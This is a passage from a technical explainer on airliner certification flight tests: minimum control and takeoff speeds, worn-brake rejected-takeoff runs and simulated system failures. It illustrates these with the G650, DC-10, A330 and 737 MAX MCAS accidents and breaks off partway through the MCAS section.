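Throttle cuts are still useful for the much larger number of takeoffs from which applicants calculate runway distances. If most of the engine-out data come from throttle cuts, the FAA asks for at least a few fuel cuts to confirm the results. Fuel cuts can matter more on propeller airplanes, because they let the dead engine's propeller settle into the position it would take after a real failure.

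### On approach, and with propellers

During an approach the engines give little thrust, so losing one causes only a mild swing. The worst case is usually an engine failing just after the pilot has abandoned the landing and called for full power, so the crew tests VMCL with the working engine at that power. The rolling test is included because an airplane near the ground may have to turn, and a pilot who needs most of the roll control to keep the wings level cannot turn it.

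A partial engine failure can be worse than a complete one. When a propeller engine stops, many airplanes automatically feather its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air to cut their drag. A fault in the fuel control might drop the engine to idle without triggering this, and the propeller would then create more drag than a feathered one. The rule requires the crew to simulate the most critical kind of failure expected in service, so an applicant whose design could fail this way has to test the partial failure.

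### Unfavorable engines and standard conditions

Strong engines are the unfavorable case for VMC, whereas weak engines are the unfavorable case in climb tests. The thrust a manufacturer guarantees is a minimum, so the FAA wants VMC based on the most thrust that can reasonably be expected from a production engine. If the extra thrust raises the uneven force on the imaginary airliner by 4%, VMC rises by 2%, from 112 knots to 114. The applicant must also use the least favorable center of gravity and consider the largest approved fuel imbalance between the wings.

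A test crew rarely gets standard conditions, since engines make less thrust in the thin air at a safe height. Engineers correct for this with the yawing-moment coefficient:

$$C_N = \frac{(T+D)\,y}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 S\, b}$$

where *S* is the wing area and *b* the wingspan. The airplane runs out of rudder at about the same coefficient whatever the thrust, so VMC varies with the square root of the uneven force. Suppose the crew could get only 96 of the 100 kilonewtons and found VMC at 109.5 knots. The corrected value is

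$$109.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{100}{96}} \approx 112\ \text{knots}$$

The FAA accepts this shortcut for corrections of up to 5% in thrust, and only if the pilot was using no more than 95% of the permitted pedal force. Beyond those limits, the pilot might not be able to push the rudder to its stop, and the coefficient would no longer be constant. The same method lets an applicant publish lower values of VMC for high or hot airports. Where the uneven force falls to 80 kilonewtons, VMC is about 100 knots.

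### From VMC to takeoff speeds

During takeoff, the pilot begins to raise the nose at the rotation speed (VR). After an engine failure, the airplane must reach the takeoff safety speed (V2) by the time it is 35 feet above the runway. Both speeds have lower limits that depend on the minimum control speed (VMC).

| Minimum | At 55 tonnes (knots) | At 70 tonnes (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| VR: 1.05 times VMC | 118 | 118 |
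| V2: 1.10 times VMC | 123 | 123 |
| V2: 1.13 times the reference stall speed | 119 | 134 |

The rudder determines the lowest V2 at 55 tonnes, and the wing determines it at 70 tonnes. VR also cannot be lower than the decision speed, V1. The 70-tonne airliner has a V1 of 140 knots, so its VR and V2 are above all of these minimums.

VMCG sets a lower limit on V1. The applicant may not assume an engine failure below VMCG, and V1 must be at least the assumed failure speed plus the speed the airplane gains before the pilot reacts.

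Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep these speeds low. At constant acceleration, the distance an airplane needs to reach a given speed grows with the square of that speed, so taking off at 150 knots instead of 135 would require about 23% more runway.

### Lifting off as slowly as possible

The wing also limits how slowly an airplane can take off. An airplane that leaves the ground too slowly may be unable to climb, so the applicant has to establish the minimum unstick speed (VMU), the lowest speed at which it can safely lift off and keep flying. In one accepted technique, the pilot holds the control fully back while the airplane accelerates. The nose comes up early, and the airplane rolls on its main wheels until the wing and engines can lift it. The pilot then climbs without lowering the nose.

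The wing may be very close to its maximum lift when the airplane leaves the runway. The FAA permits a liftoff below the normal stall-warning speed if the crew feels no more than light buffeting. The applicant may switch off the stick shaker, though the FAA advises extreme caution and a thorough knowledge of how the airplane stalls near the ground and away from it.

On some long airplanes, the tail touches the runway before the wing reaches its limit. Test crews take off in these airplanes with the tail scraping the ground, and the FAA accepts the result if the tail is in contact for about half the time the airplane takes to accelerate from 96% of its liftoff speed to liftoff.

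When the pilot raises the nose as fast as practicable, normal liftoff must happen at no less than 110% of VMU with all engines running, or 105% with one failed. If the imaginary airliner's VMU were 120 knots with all engines running and 124 with one failed, its lowest liftoff speeds would be 132 and 130 knots. Airplanes whose tails keep them from raising the nose any further may use 108% and 104%.

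The crew also makes deliberate mistakes. With an engine out, it starts to raise the nose 5 knots early, and the airplane may be no more than 5 knots below V2 at 35 feet. With all engines running, the crew starts to raise the nose up to 10 knots early, and in another run raises it 2 degrees too high. The takeoff may not be more than 1% longer than the published distance. Any stall warning makes the result unacceptable, because the FAA presumes that an airline pilot who got one would abandon the planned climb to recover.

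### The G650 at Roswell

Gulfstream's G650, a business jet, had to meet the same part 25 rules as an airliner. On April 2, 2011, a Gulfstream crew was measuring takeoffs with one engine at idle at Roswell, New Mexico. The company needed the results for certification and for the takeoff speeds in the flight manual. It had also guaranteed that the airplane could take off within about 6,000 feet. The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) describes what went wrong.

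The G650 kept reaching 35 feet at a speed above its target V2. Gulfstream had set V2 at the lowest value the rules allowed, 1.13 times the reference stall speed, and worked backward to the rotation and liftoff speeds using the speed gains of an earlier model, the G550. The G650 gained more speed after liftoff than the G550, so it could not meet the target. Gulfstream did not check the speeds against its own VMU results or in a simulation of the maneuver.

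Instead, it tried to solve the problem by changing how the pilots flew. In February the test team found that a sudden pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the control column worked best. The airplane was still about 3 knots too fast, and 75 pounds is the most the rules allow. The lead flight test engineer later told a pilot that FAA pilots would have to be able to do it too, and that "it can't be this hard a technique". By the day of the accident the pilot was pulling more gently, but he was also raising the nose past its 9-degree target sooner after each rotation. All 11 completed takeoffs that day exceeded their speed targets, by 4 to 12 knots.

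On the twelfth attempt, the copilot pulled the right engine back to idle at 105 knots. The pilot began raising the nose at about 127 knots and did not pause at 9 degrees. The outer right wing stalled as the airplane left the ground. The stick shaker first activated 1.7 seconds later, and the right wingtip hit the runway less than half a second after that. The airplane slid into a concrete structure and burned. All four people on board survived the impact but died in the fire.

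### How Gulfstream got the stall angle wrong

Near the ground, a wing produces more lift at a given angle of attack but stalls at a lower angle. Gulfstream expected the G650's wing to stall at 14.7 degrees in free air at the accident settings. It had assumed, from wind tunnel tests and earlier programs, that the ground reduced this angle by 2 degrees. The lead flight test engineer changed the reduction to 1.6 degrees after misinterpreting the VMU results, and so predicted a stall at 13.1 degrees. The wing stalled at about 11.2 degrees. Gulfstream later calculated a reduction of up to 3.25 degrees, about twice the figure it had been using.

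The company had also raised the stick shaker's setting from 11.6 to 12.3 degrees because warnings were interrupting the tests. This left a predicted margin of 0.8 degrees, but the warning would actually have come too late even at the old setting.

The wing had stalled in the same way on two earlier flights:

| Flight | Test | Stall angle the team expected | Actual stall angle | Explanation at the time |
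|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2010 | VMU | 12.2° | 11.6° | The pilot raised the nose too far |
| March 14, 2011 | Takeoff with one engine at idle | At least 13° | 11.0° | Sideways airflow, with the yaw damper off |
| April 2, 2011 | Takeoff with one engine at idle | 13.1° | 11.2° | (Accident) |

On both earlier flights, the airplane rolled 8 degrees to the right just after liftoff, and the other pilot pushed the nose down in time. After the first, the crew repeated the test immediately. After the second, the pilots correctly attributed the roll to a stall while they were still in the cockpit. The lead engineer was also worried about a stall. But the instruments had recorded an angle of attack of 11.5 degrees, 1.5 degrees below the predicted stall, so he and the senior test pilot decided that the cause was a sideways disturbance, made worse because the yaw damper, a system that steadies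 the nose, was off. They agreed to wait until the damper was back in service.

This reasoning used the prediction to dismiss the evidence against it. If the airplane had stalled, the predicted stall angle was wrong, and the data from the two flights were enough to work out the right one. The NTSB concluded that a proper analysis could have shown this before the accident. Gulfstream had done such analyses after similar rolls on two earlier programs, one in which a wingtip struck the runway and one that ended in a hard landing. Both happened in certification tests with the FAA taking part, whereas the G650 rolls caused no damage and happened in company development tests, in which the FAA had little or no direct role.

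### The limit that nobody enforced

The takeoff tests were in effect a bounded failure search, since the crew had to fly close to a stall without reaching it. The limit was calculated, and several of the protections depended on the same calculation. The pilots relied on the stick shaker and on a cockpit marker showing the nose angle at which it would operate, and the engineers judged both safe by comparing them with the predicted stall. A single error in the calculation therefore caused the warning, the display and the review of the earlier rolls to fail.

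The day before the accident, the lead engineer told the team, as a separate rule, to discontinue a takeoff if the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial part of it. The rule was not on the test cards, and team members had different ideas about when a pilot could exceed the 9-degree target. The team should have used the rule on the tenth takeoff, two before the last, when the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after liftoff. Instead, an engineer in the ground trailer reported that the angle was a little high, the pilot explained why, and the tests continued. On the last takeoff, the airplane passed 11 degrees about a tenth of a second before the wing stalled, too late for anyone to act on the rule.

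Gulfstream had rated the test as high risk, but its hazard analysis did not list a stall at low altitude. The company had not assigned anyone in the trailer to watch the nose angle and call a stop. It was also short of time, because its five-year certification window would close in September. Two days before the crash, the FAA's Atlanta office wrote that the pace of the company's schedule was unrealistic.

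The NTSB points out that a company can run these tests safely without knowing the exact stall angle near the ground, provided it has calculated the takeoff speeds correctly. At a higher speed, the wing needs a smaller angle to lift the same weight. After the accident, Gulfstream recalculated the speeds for that takeoff, raising VR from 127 knots to 137 and V2 from 135 to 150. With those speeds, the pilot would not have had to try to meet a target the airplane could not reach.

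Gulfstream also changed its tests so that the pilot could no longer pitch above 9 degrees before liftoff was confirmed, and the stick shaker had to activate at least 1 degree below the stall angle near the ground. Engineers at the test site compared each takeoff with a simulation in real time and would stop if they could not explain a difference. The flight-control computer now continuously calculates the stall angle from the airplane's height. To help keep the 6,000-foot guarantee at higher speeds, the company raised the maximum takeoff thrust by 5%. The FAA certified the G650 in September 2012.

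The NTSB made ten recommendations. It asked Gulfstream to commission an audit of its safety management before its next major certification program and to share what it had learned with other manufacturers. It asked the FAA and the Flight Test Safety Committee, an independent body, for guidance on running test programs and better coordination of high-risk flights with airports and their fire crews. Another recommendation to the FAA concerned the possibility that other manufacturers were also overestimating the angle at which their airplanes would stall near the ground.

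## Maximum-energy rejected takeoff

A crew that loses an engine before V1 can stop on the runway, a maneuver called a rejected takeoff. The hardest stop an airline crew should face begins at V1, in an airplane at its heaviest, with brakes due for replacement. A test crew has to make that stop before the FAA certifies the airliner, and the FAA accepts that the stop may ruin the brakes, wheels and tires.

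The FAA can accept the damage because the test is meant to show that the airplane stops and everyone on board could get out. Brakes that stayed usable after such a stop would have to be heavier, and airplanes would carry the extra weight on every flight.

### Where the energy goes

The energy the brakes have to deal with is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

where *m* is the airplane's mass and *v* its speed over the ground. Take a third imaginary airliner, which weighs 350 tonnes, has 12 braked wheels and begins to stop at 90 meters per second (175 knots). Its energy is about 1.4 gigajoules, or 118 megajoules for each brake. That is roughly the heat from burning three and a half liters of gasoline inside each wheel.

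If the airplane slows by 3 meters per second every second, it stops in 30 seconds. The brakes absorb the most power at the start, because power is the braking force multiplied by the speed. Each brake initially absorbs nearly 8 megawatts, twice its average over the stop.

A brake is a stack of discs that pistons squeeze together, and half of the discs turn with the wheel. The temperature rise is the energy divided by the product of the stack's mass and its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. The table uses an assumed stack mass of 70 kilograms when new and 50 when worn, and an assumed specific heat of 1,600 joules per kilogram per degree, a rough average for hot carbon. It leaves out air drag, which would take some of the energy, and heat that escapes into the wheel.

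| Speed at start of stop | Total energy | Energy per brake | Temperature rise, new | Temperature rise, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m/s (175 knots) | 1.42 GJ | 118 MJ | 1,050°C | 1,480°C |
| 94.5 m/s (184 knots) | 1.56 GJ | 130 MJ | 1,160°C | 1,630°C |

The airplane in the second row is only 5% faster, but its brakes have to absorb 10% more energy. A 9-knot tailwind would be enough to add that much speed, and so would a runway about 3,300 feet above sea level, because an airplane in thinner air needs a higher ground speed for the same airspeed. Brake wear matters even more, since a worn stack has less mass to heat.

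### The test run

The applicant normally makes at least six accelerate-stop runs at a range of weights, speeds and energies. Only the maximum-energy run has to use worn brakes. Engineers can correct the others with results from a dynamometer, a machine on which a brake stops a heavy spinning flywheel. The FAA guide describes the maximum-energy run in these steps:

1. The crew loads the airplane to at least its maximum takeoff weight. Each brake has no more than 10% of its permitted wear left. This allowance makes the test safer and easier to arrange, and engineers correct the measured distance to that of fully worn brakes.
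2. The crew taxis for at least three miles with all engines running and makes three full stops, so the brakes are already warm.
3. The pilot accelerates to the chosen speed, closes the throttles and brakes fully. On a dry runway, the published stopping distance may not take credit for reverse thrust.
4. For five minutes after the stop, firefighters stay back and nobody cools the brakes.

The FAA used to let applicants run the test from a landing and calculate the heat that taxiing and accelerating would have added. It stopped allowing this because service experience showed that those calculations were inaccurate.

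| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Stays in the tires, wheels and brakes for five minutes | Needs extinguishing sooner, or would engulf more of the airplane during an evacuation |
| Tires | Go flat through their fuse plugs, even late in the stop if the pilot can still steer | Any tire or wheel explodes |
| Brakes | Need repair before the airplane can leave the runway | Slow the airplane less than the published distances assume |

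Fuse plugs are small plugs in the wheel that melt when the wheel gets dangerously hot and let the gas out of the tire before it bursts. If they release during the run and lengthen the stop, the applicant has to use the longer distance.

Plugs that melt too easily are also dangerous, because an airplane's tires could deflate during takeoff if it leaves again soon after landing. The applicant therefore also has to show that the plugs stay intact after a stop at the maximum landing energy. The crew taxis three miles before the stop and three miles after it, then parks out of the wind until the plugs have passed their peak temperature. If an airplane cannot pass under every landing condition, its flight manual can require a wait on the ground after the landings that heat the brakes most.

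Brakes must also pass dynamometer tests. EASA's equipment standard includes 100 stops at the design landing energy and a separate accelerate-stop test. After the high-energy stop, testers must apply the parking brake for at least three minutes and show that the assembly stays in acceptable condition for at least five minutes, according to the text of section 25.735 on LegalFix.

### The DC-10 at Dallas/Fort Worth

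American regulators did not always require worn brakes for this test. On May 21, 1988, an American Airlines DC-10-30 was taking off from Dallas/Fort Worth for Frankfurt when a warning told the crew that the slats, panels on the front of the wing, were not in matching positions. The warning came almost exactly at V1, and the captain rejected the takeoff. The airplane reached 178 knots over the ground, slowed normally for five or six seconds to about 130 knots, and then lost most of its braking. It left the runway at 97 knots and stopped about 1,000 feet beyond the end. Eight of the 254 people on board were injured, two seriously.

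The slats had been in the correct position. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990) on the warning system reports that, according to the manufacturer, the airplane would have been controllable even with the slats in the wrong position.

Eight of the ten brakes had failed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), written seven weeks after the accident, reports that all eight were close to their wear limits the day before it, but still within them. They failed during the stop because they wore down so far that pistons displaced their seals and fluid leaked out.

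The airplane weighed 557,900 pounds, so at 178 knots it had about 1.06 gigajoules (782 million foot-pounds) of kinetic energy. This matches the NTSB's estimate, which was 87% of the energy the brakes were designed to absorb. Slowing to 130 knots removed just under half of the airplane's energy, and drag and reverse thrust accounted for some of that. The NTSB concluded that the brakes had failed at 36% of the design requirement.

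The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990) on the brakes blames inadequate certification and test procedures for the failure. It lists several faults in the tests:

- The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had used only new brakes.
- It had made the runway tests from a landing, which limited both the energy and the time the brakes spent absorbing it at the highest rate.
- The braking forces on the dynamometer did not match those in a real maximum-energy stop.
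- Nobody had tested on a runway what happened when the friction material wore away and steel rubbed on steel.

Even after the accident, the NTSB found that tests had shown enough capacity for only 840 to 860 million foot-pounds, while the FAA had certified the airplane for 898 million.

The danger was foreseeable. Britain's aviation authority had long required dynamometer tests of worn brakes and used the results to set stricter wear limits. The American tests had a clear pass criterion, but the brakes tested were in better condition than many in service.

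The FAA soon ordered brake inspections of long-range DC-10s (Los Angeles Times, *FAA Orders Special Brake Inspections on Long-Range DC-10s*) and later set new brake wear limits for other airliners already flying. Rules for new designs came only with the FAA's *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), nearly ten years after the accident. It introduced the worn-brake run and based published stopping distances on fully worn brakes.

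The FAA's *Revision of Braking Systems* (2000) proposed an additional dynamometer test with a new brake, so that applicants could not assume a worn brake was always the worst case. Applicants must now show on the dynamometer that the brakes can absorb the maximum energy throughout their wear range.

### Time for the pilot to act

The stopping distance also depends on how quickly the pilot acts, and the FAA has changed its allowance for this twice. Before 1978, the rules defined V1 as the speed at which an engine failed. Read literally, this meant that the pilot noticed the failure instantly. The agency instead treated V1 as the speed at which the pilot recognized the failure, and added one second for each later action, such as closing the throttles or raising the spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift).

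The 1978 rule separated the two speeds and introduced today's requirement that V1 allow for the pilot's reaction time. It also required applicants to assume that the airplane kept accelerating for two seconds after V1. Applicants had to calculate a stop with all engines running as well, because many rejected takeoffs don't involve engine failure.

In 1998 the FAA replaced the two seconds of acceleration with a fixed distance equal to two seconds of travel at V1. Suppose the 350-tonne airliner has a V1 of 90 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² at takeoff thrust and decelerates at 3 m/s² when braking.

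| Rule | Distance in the two seconds | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Total after V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 184 m | 94 m/s | 1,473 m | 1,657 m |
| 1998 | 180 m | 90 m/s | 1,350 m | 1,530 m |

In this simplified case, the newer allowance is 127 meters shorter and the brakes have 8% less energy to absorb. So the rule that made the brake test harder also made this part of the distance calculation less strict. Applicants must still count any speed the airplane gains past V1 while the engines wind down.

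The two seconds are for carrying out the stop, and the pilot must already have decided and begun to act by V1. The NTSB (1990) had asked the FAA to make this clear in the definition of V1, and the 1998 rule removed the words "takeoff decision speed" from that definition. If the pilot of the imaginary airliner began braking two seconds late, with the engines still at takeoff thrust, the airliner would use up the whole allowance and need another 127 meters.

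To measure reaction times, applicant and FAA pilots make the stops with their feet on the rudder pedals, away from the brakes. If they react to an engine failure in less than a second, the applicant must still allow a full second.

### The 777-9 and the 737-10

Boeing's *Heat is on* (2026) describes the test of the company's new long-range airliner, the 777-9, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The crew loaded the airplane to its maximum takeoff weight, accelerated to about 190 knots and stopped without reverse thrust, using brakes machined down to 100% worn. The brakes passed 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit (1,371 degrees Celsius), and the fuse plugs melted as intended. Emergency crews waited five minutes before spraying water.

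Boeing says the brakes generated "over a billion foot-pounds of torque", but the figure makes sense only as energy, which is measured in the same unit. An airplane of 350 tonnes, close to the 777-9's maximum weight, has about 1.2 billion foot-pounds of kinetic energy at that speed.

Boeing's *Testing the new 737-10's brakes to the max* (2026) gives more detail about a smaller airplane. The team first tested the brakes at lower speeds and weights, and on wet and dry runways. For the final run, the airplane weighed 89,765 kilograms, its brakes were within 2% of their wear limit, and the pilot began braking at 180 knots. It stopped about 11,000 feet along a 15,000-foot runway. By the formula above, the airplane had 385 megajoules of energy when braking began, or 96 for each of its four brakes.

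All four brakes lasted the five minutes, and the pilot, Kevin Zeznick, said the stopping distances were very close to predictions. The 737 MAX family uses brakes from two suppliers, so Boeing did the test twice. These details come from Boeing's own accounts, which include neither the predicted nor the measured distances.

Boeing also had a commercial interest in the result. One of its certification engineers explained that better braking can let airlines carry more passengers or cargo. The two maximum-energy runs were a very small part of the flight test program, which took 976 flights according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026).

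### What one run leaves to calculation

A single successful run is weak statistical evidence that a brake design is reliable. A design that failed 90% of the time would still pass one run in ten. The run is persuasive mainly because the conditions are severe and engineers can compare the result with their prediction and with the dynamometer tests.

The FAA limits how far applicants can extrapolate from this test. An airline may not take off with more potential brake energy than the applicant demonstrated or, if lower, the brake's approved rating. For flutter clearance, by contrast, applicants can rely on calculation for speeds that no crew has flown, up to 15% above the design dive speed.

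Engineers calculate other cases within the demonstrated energy limit. If the 350-tonne airliner has demonstrated 1.42 gigajoules, the same brakes could stop it at 300 tonnes from 97 meters per second, or 189 knots. *Modelling and Computation of the Maximum Braking Energy Speed* extends this kind of calculation to altitude, runway slope and wind, and its results agree well with approved data for the Boeing 737-400.

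Applicants rely even more on calculation for wet runways. They work out tire grip from standard formulas based on older measurements, then reduce it to allow for the anti-skid system, which releases the brakes when a wheel starts to lock. Crews test that system on a wet runway but don't have to repeat the maximum-energy stop there.

Tires can also fail before the stop begins. In March 1978, two tires on a Continental Airlines DC-10 failed just before V1 on a wet runway at Los Angeles. The airplane overran the runway and caught fire, and two passengers died, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*.

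Faulty maintenance can also undo a good design in ways that a certification run can't reveal. FLYING's *Maintenance Error Caused American Airlines 737 Runway Incident* reports that mechanics had swapped brake hoses and wiring on a Boeing 737-800 that overran a runway after landing at Dallas/Fort Worth in 2024.

The runway test also does not show how much more energy the brakes could have taken. Engineers sometimes look for that limit on the dynamometer. When another company wants to sell replacement steel discs and cannot get the airplane maker's requirements, the FAA accepts a series of stops, each with about 5% more energy than the last. The series ends when the pistons are about to leave their cylinders or the braking becomes too weak. The company makes at least two stops at that level with the original brake and two with its own, and the results should be similar.

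## Simulated system failures

Crews and engineers simulate most system failures, though the brakes in a maximum-energy stop really are worn out. They open a circuit breaker, close a valve, pull back a throttle or feed a false command to a computer, then watch how the rest of the airplane responds. Engineers call this failure injection. Their findings depend heavily on where in the system they put the fault and how they expect pilots to react.

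### Where the fault goes in

Suppose one sensor feeds both a computer that moves a control surface and a warning in the cockpit. Engineers could simulate a fault by making the sensor give a false reading. The surface would move and the warning would sound, as in a real failure. Engineers could also skip the sensor and command the surface to move. This is easier to control and repeat, and one test can stand for every failure that moves the surface in the same way. But the warning would stay silent, so the pilots in the test would face an easier problem than in a real failure.

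For autopilot tests, the FAA expects engineers to inject most faults near the end of the chain, typically as a false command to a control surface, the guidance system or the engines. They must be able to insert and remove the fault at will, and the fault must represent the worst overall effect of the failure. The tests should also cover any failure marked for checking in the system safety assessment.

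Engineers can do this work in three places. On a ground rig, they connect real components in a laboratory, sometimes in a full-size frame of the airplane's control systems, and can fail them without endangering anyone. In a simulator, pilots can meet failures too dangerous to fly, but the airplane they fly is only as accurate as its mathematical model. In flight, the air, the engines and the structure are real, and so is the danger. The FAA's flight test guide allows a mixture:

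| Simulated failure | Where | Why there |
|---|---|---|
| Ground power connected with the wrong polarity | Laboratory | Flying would add nothing |
| Loss of part of the electrical distribution system | The airplane, by opening circuit breakers | Other systems may react badly |
| Landing on emergency power alone | In flight in clear weather; a simulator will do for night and cloud | Crews need to fly the real landing only in its safer form |
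| Autopilot fault at a weight and loading the test airplane cannot reach | Simulator | No other way to test it |
| Engine-control fault | The airplane, on the ground where possible | The engines may respond unexpectedly |
| Loss of cabin pressure | In flight, at maximum altitude | The leak depends on the outside air |

Some failures have to be simulated in flight because several effects combine only there. The applicant must show that the airplane can fly safely for at least five minutes without its normal electrical power, starting at its maximum altitude and using the fuel that makes the engines most likely to stop and hardest to restart. On one design, heat from the stopped engines turned fuel in the lines to vapor, and neither engine would restart. Engineers testing only the electrical system on a rig could have missed this because the problem was in the fuel.

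### Losing cabin pressure

Airliners keep their cabin altitude, the altitude at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin, at 8,000 feet or lower. If the pressurization system fails, the cabin altitude rises toward the airplane's actual altitude. In an airliner that flies above 25,000 feet, the cabin altitude may not exceed 15,000 feet after any reasonably probable failure of the system.

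To test this, engineers identify the worst such failure. If several could be the worst, the crew flies a separate test for each. The FAA recommends using an airplane that leaks as much as the design permits and setting the cabin altitude warning, which normally operates at 10,000 feet, to go off as late as its tolerance allows. The crew levels off at the maximum operating altitude and starts the failure. Everyone puts on an oxygen mask immediately but does nothing else until 17 seconds after the warning. The pilot then begins an emergency descent to below 15,000 feet.

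The 17-second delay represents the time an airline crew would take to work out what has happened. Suppose the airplane starts at 39,000 feet and descends at 6,000 feet per minute, reaching 15,000 feet in four minutes. Including the delay, the cabin has 257 seconds to climb from 10,000 to 15,000 feet. To pass, a cabin that climbs steadily can gain no more than about 1,170 feet per minute. At that rate, if the crew waited a full minute before descending, the cabin would reach about 15,800 feet and fail the test.

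This search is limited, and the crew knows the failure, the delay and the pass criterion before takeoff. It leaves out failures that are not reasonably probable, such as a burst window, which would depressurize the cabin much faster.

### Engine controls

A failure in one engine, or in a system that controls it, must not stop the other engines from running safely or force the crew to act immediately. Some airliner computers, including autothrottles and devices that match engine speeds, can affect several engines at once, so a fault in one of them could spread from engine to engine.

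The FAA therefore says applicants may need to simulate faults in these systems during flight tests. Crews may cut electrical power to selected control components or pull a throttle back suddenly. The FAA warns that the results "may not be entirely predictable". It asks for a detailed plan that lists every failure to be simulated, along with safe altitudes and airspeeds. The applicant should run the tests on the ground, with the engines installed on the airplane, if that would not compromise the results.

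In simulated failure tests, the applicant chooses the faults and knows what counts as a pass, but nobody can be sure what each fault will do. The crew is looking for unexpected behavior, whereas in flutter clearance an unexpected reading is a reason to stop. The precautions therefore have to protect the crew even if the predictions are wrong.

### Runaway autopilots

An autopilot fault can drive a control surface to its limit rapidly or slowly, or make it swing back and forth. Engineers check the effects of this swinging either mostly by calculation, with some supporting flight data, or mostly by flight tests. They cover every frequency the fault could produce, down to 0.2 cycles per second, to make sure the loads stay within the structure's limits.

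For the other cases, the crew injects the fault and the test pilot judges when an airline pilot flying in cloud would recognize the need to act. That recognition has to come from the airplane's behavior or a reliable warning, because the FAA does not accept movement of the control column or wheel alone. The test pilot then waits before recovering.

| Simulated failure | Wait before the pilot acts |
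|---|---|
| Loss of cabin pressure | 17 seconds after the warning |
| Fault in a system controlling all the propellers' speeds | 5 seconds after the fault |
| Autopilot fault in climb, cruise or descent | 3 seconds after recognition |
| Autopilot fault in a turn or on approach | 1 second after recognition |
| Sudden autopilot fault during an automatic landing | None |

In climb, cruise and descent, the load must stay between 0 and 2 g and the speed must not exceed VFC, the limit for flights with simulated failures. The FAA allows more than 2 g if the applicant shows that the structure can withstand the higher load.

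The wait has a large effect on the result because the speed gain rises with the square of the time. Suppose the imaginary airliner from the overspeed tests is at its operating limit of 340 knots when a fault reduces the load to 0.5 g. Its VFC is 380 knots, the lowest the rules allow. If the pilot recognizes the fault after 1 second and waits 3 more, the formula for the 5-second push gives a gain of about 9 knots, and the airplane passes easily. A pilot who took 10 seconds would gain 53 knots and reach 393, well over the limit. The airplane would pass with any response up to about 8.6 seconds, but a test at 4 seconds would not show how close that boundary is.

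Testing an autopilot fault near the ground would be dangerous, so the crew injects the worst fault at a safe height during an approach. Instruments record how far the airplane drops below its glide path. Engineers then slide the recorded path down the glide path on paper until it touches either the runway or a sloping safety line above the ground. The point on the shifted path where the pilot took over gives the lowest height at which airline crews may use the autopilot on approach.

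### The A330 at Toulouse

On June 30, 1994, an Airbus crew at Toulouse was testing how an A330's autopilot handled an engine failure soon after takeoff. The airplane had its center of gravity far aft and both engines at full takeoff thrust. With the autopilot on, the captain pulled the left engine back to idle and switched off one hydraulic system to simulate the failure.

The crew had set the autopilot to level off at only 2,000 feet. Because the airplane was climbing steeply, the autopilot had already switched to the mode that captures a selected altitude, which had no limit on how far it could raise the nose. It kept commanding a climb that needed both engines. The nose rose to about 29 degrees, and the speed fell to about 100 knots, below the minimum control speed of 118. The airplane rolled toward the idling engine. The captain reduced thrust on the other engine to regain control, but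 the airplane was too low to recover. All seven people on board died.

The official inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the thrust, the loading, the selected altitude and the captain's late takeover. Test pilots have a reason to take over late, because a crew that intervenes early does not find out whether the autopilot can cope. The delay is manageable at 15,000 feet, but near the ground it left the captain only a few seconds to act.

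The crew had chosen the engine and hydraulic failures deliberately but had not planned to combine them with altitude capture, which resulted from an ordinary setting on the autopilot panel. The FAA's current guide includes this combination for abandoned landings, with simulated engine failures both before and after altitude capture begins. A list of failures is therefore incomplete unless it includes the modes the airplane might be in when they happen.

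### What Boeing simulated on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and pushed the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that pilots normally move to trim the airplane. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again after 5 seconds.

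Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested for an unwanted MCAS command.

Boeing had considered the failure in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would, up to the maximum movement MCAS could command. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the airplane's stall behavior at low speed. Pilots then repeated the assessment in a motion simulator, and Boeing found no reason to change the hazard's classification. On the accident flights, the recorded nose-down movements lasted 9 or 10 seconds, which is about 2.5 degrees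 of movement at the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second.

Boeing simulated the last fault in the chain but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. Pilots felt the control column become heavier and saw the trim wheel beside them turn and the nose go down. A false reading would also have set off the stick shaker and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also omitted these effects.

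Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the trim motor.

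Boeing therefore classed an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major". A catastrophic classification would have required a design in which no single failure, such as one bad sensor, could cause such a command.

### What the crews faced

The same fault occurred on three flights, because the Lion Air airplane had flown with a bad sensor reading on its previous trip.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Outcome |
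|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° higher | Countered several MCAS movements, switched off the trim motor, tried it again and switched it off for good | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° higher | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few fully | 189 killed |
| Ethiopian 302 | 59° higher at first | Switched off the trim motor while the airplane was still trimmed nose-down; later data suggest the motor was on again | 157 killed |

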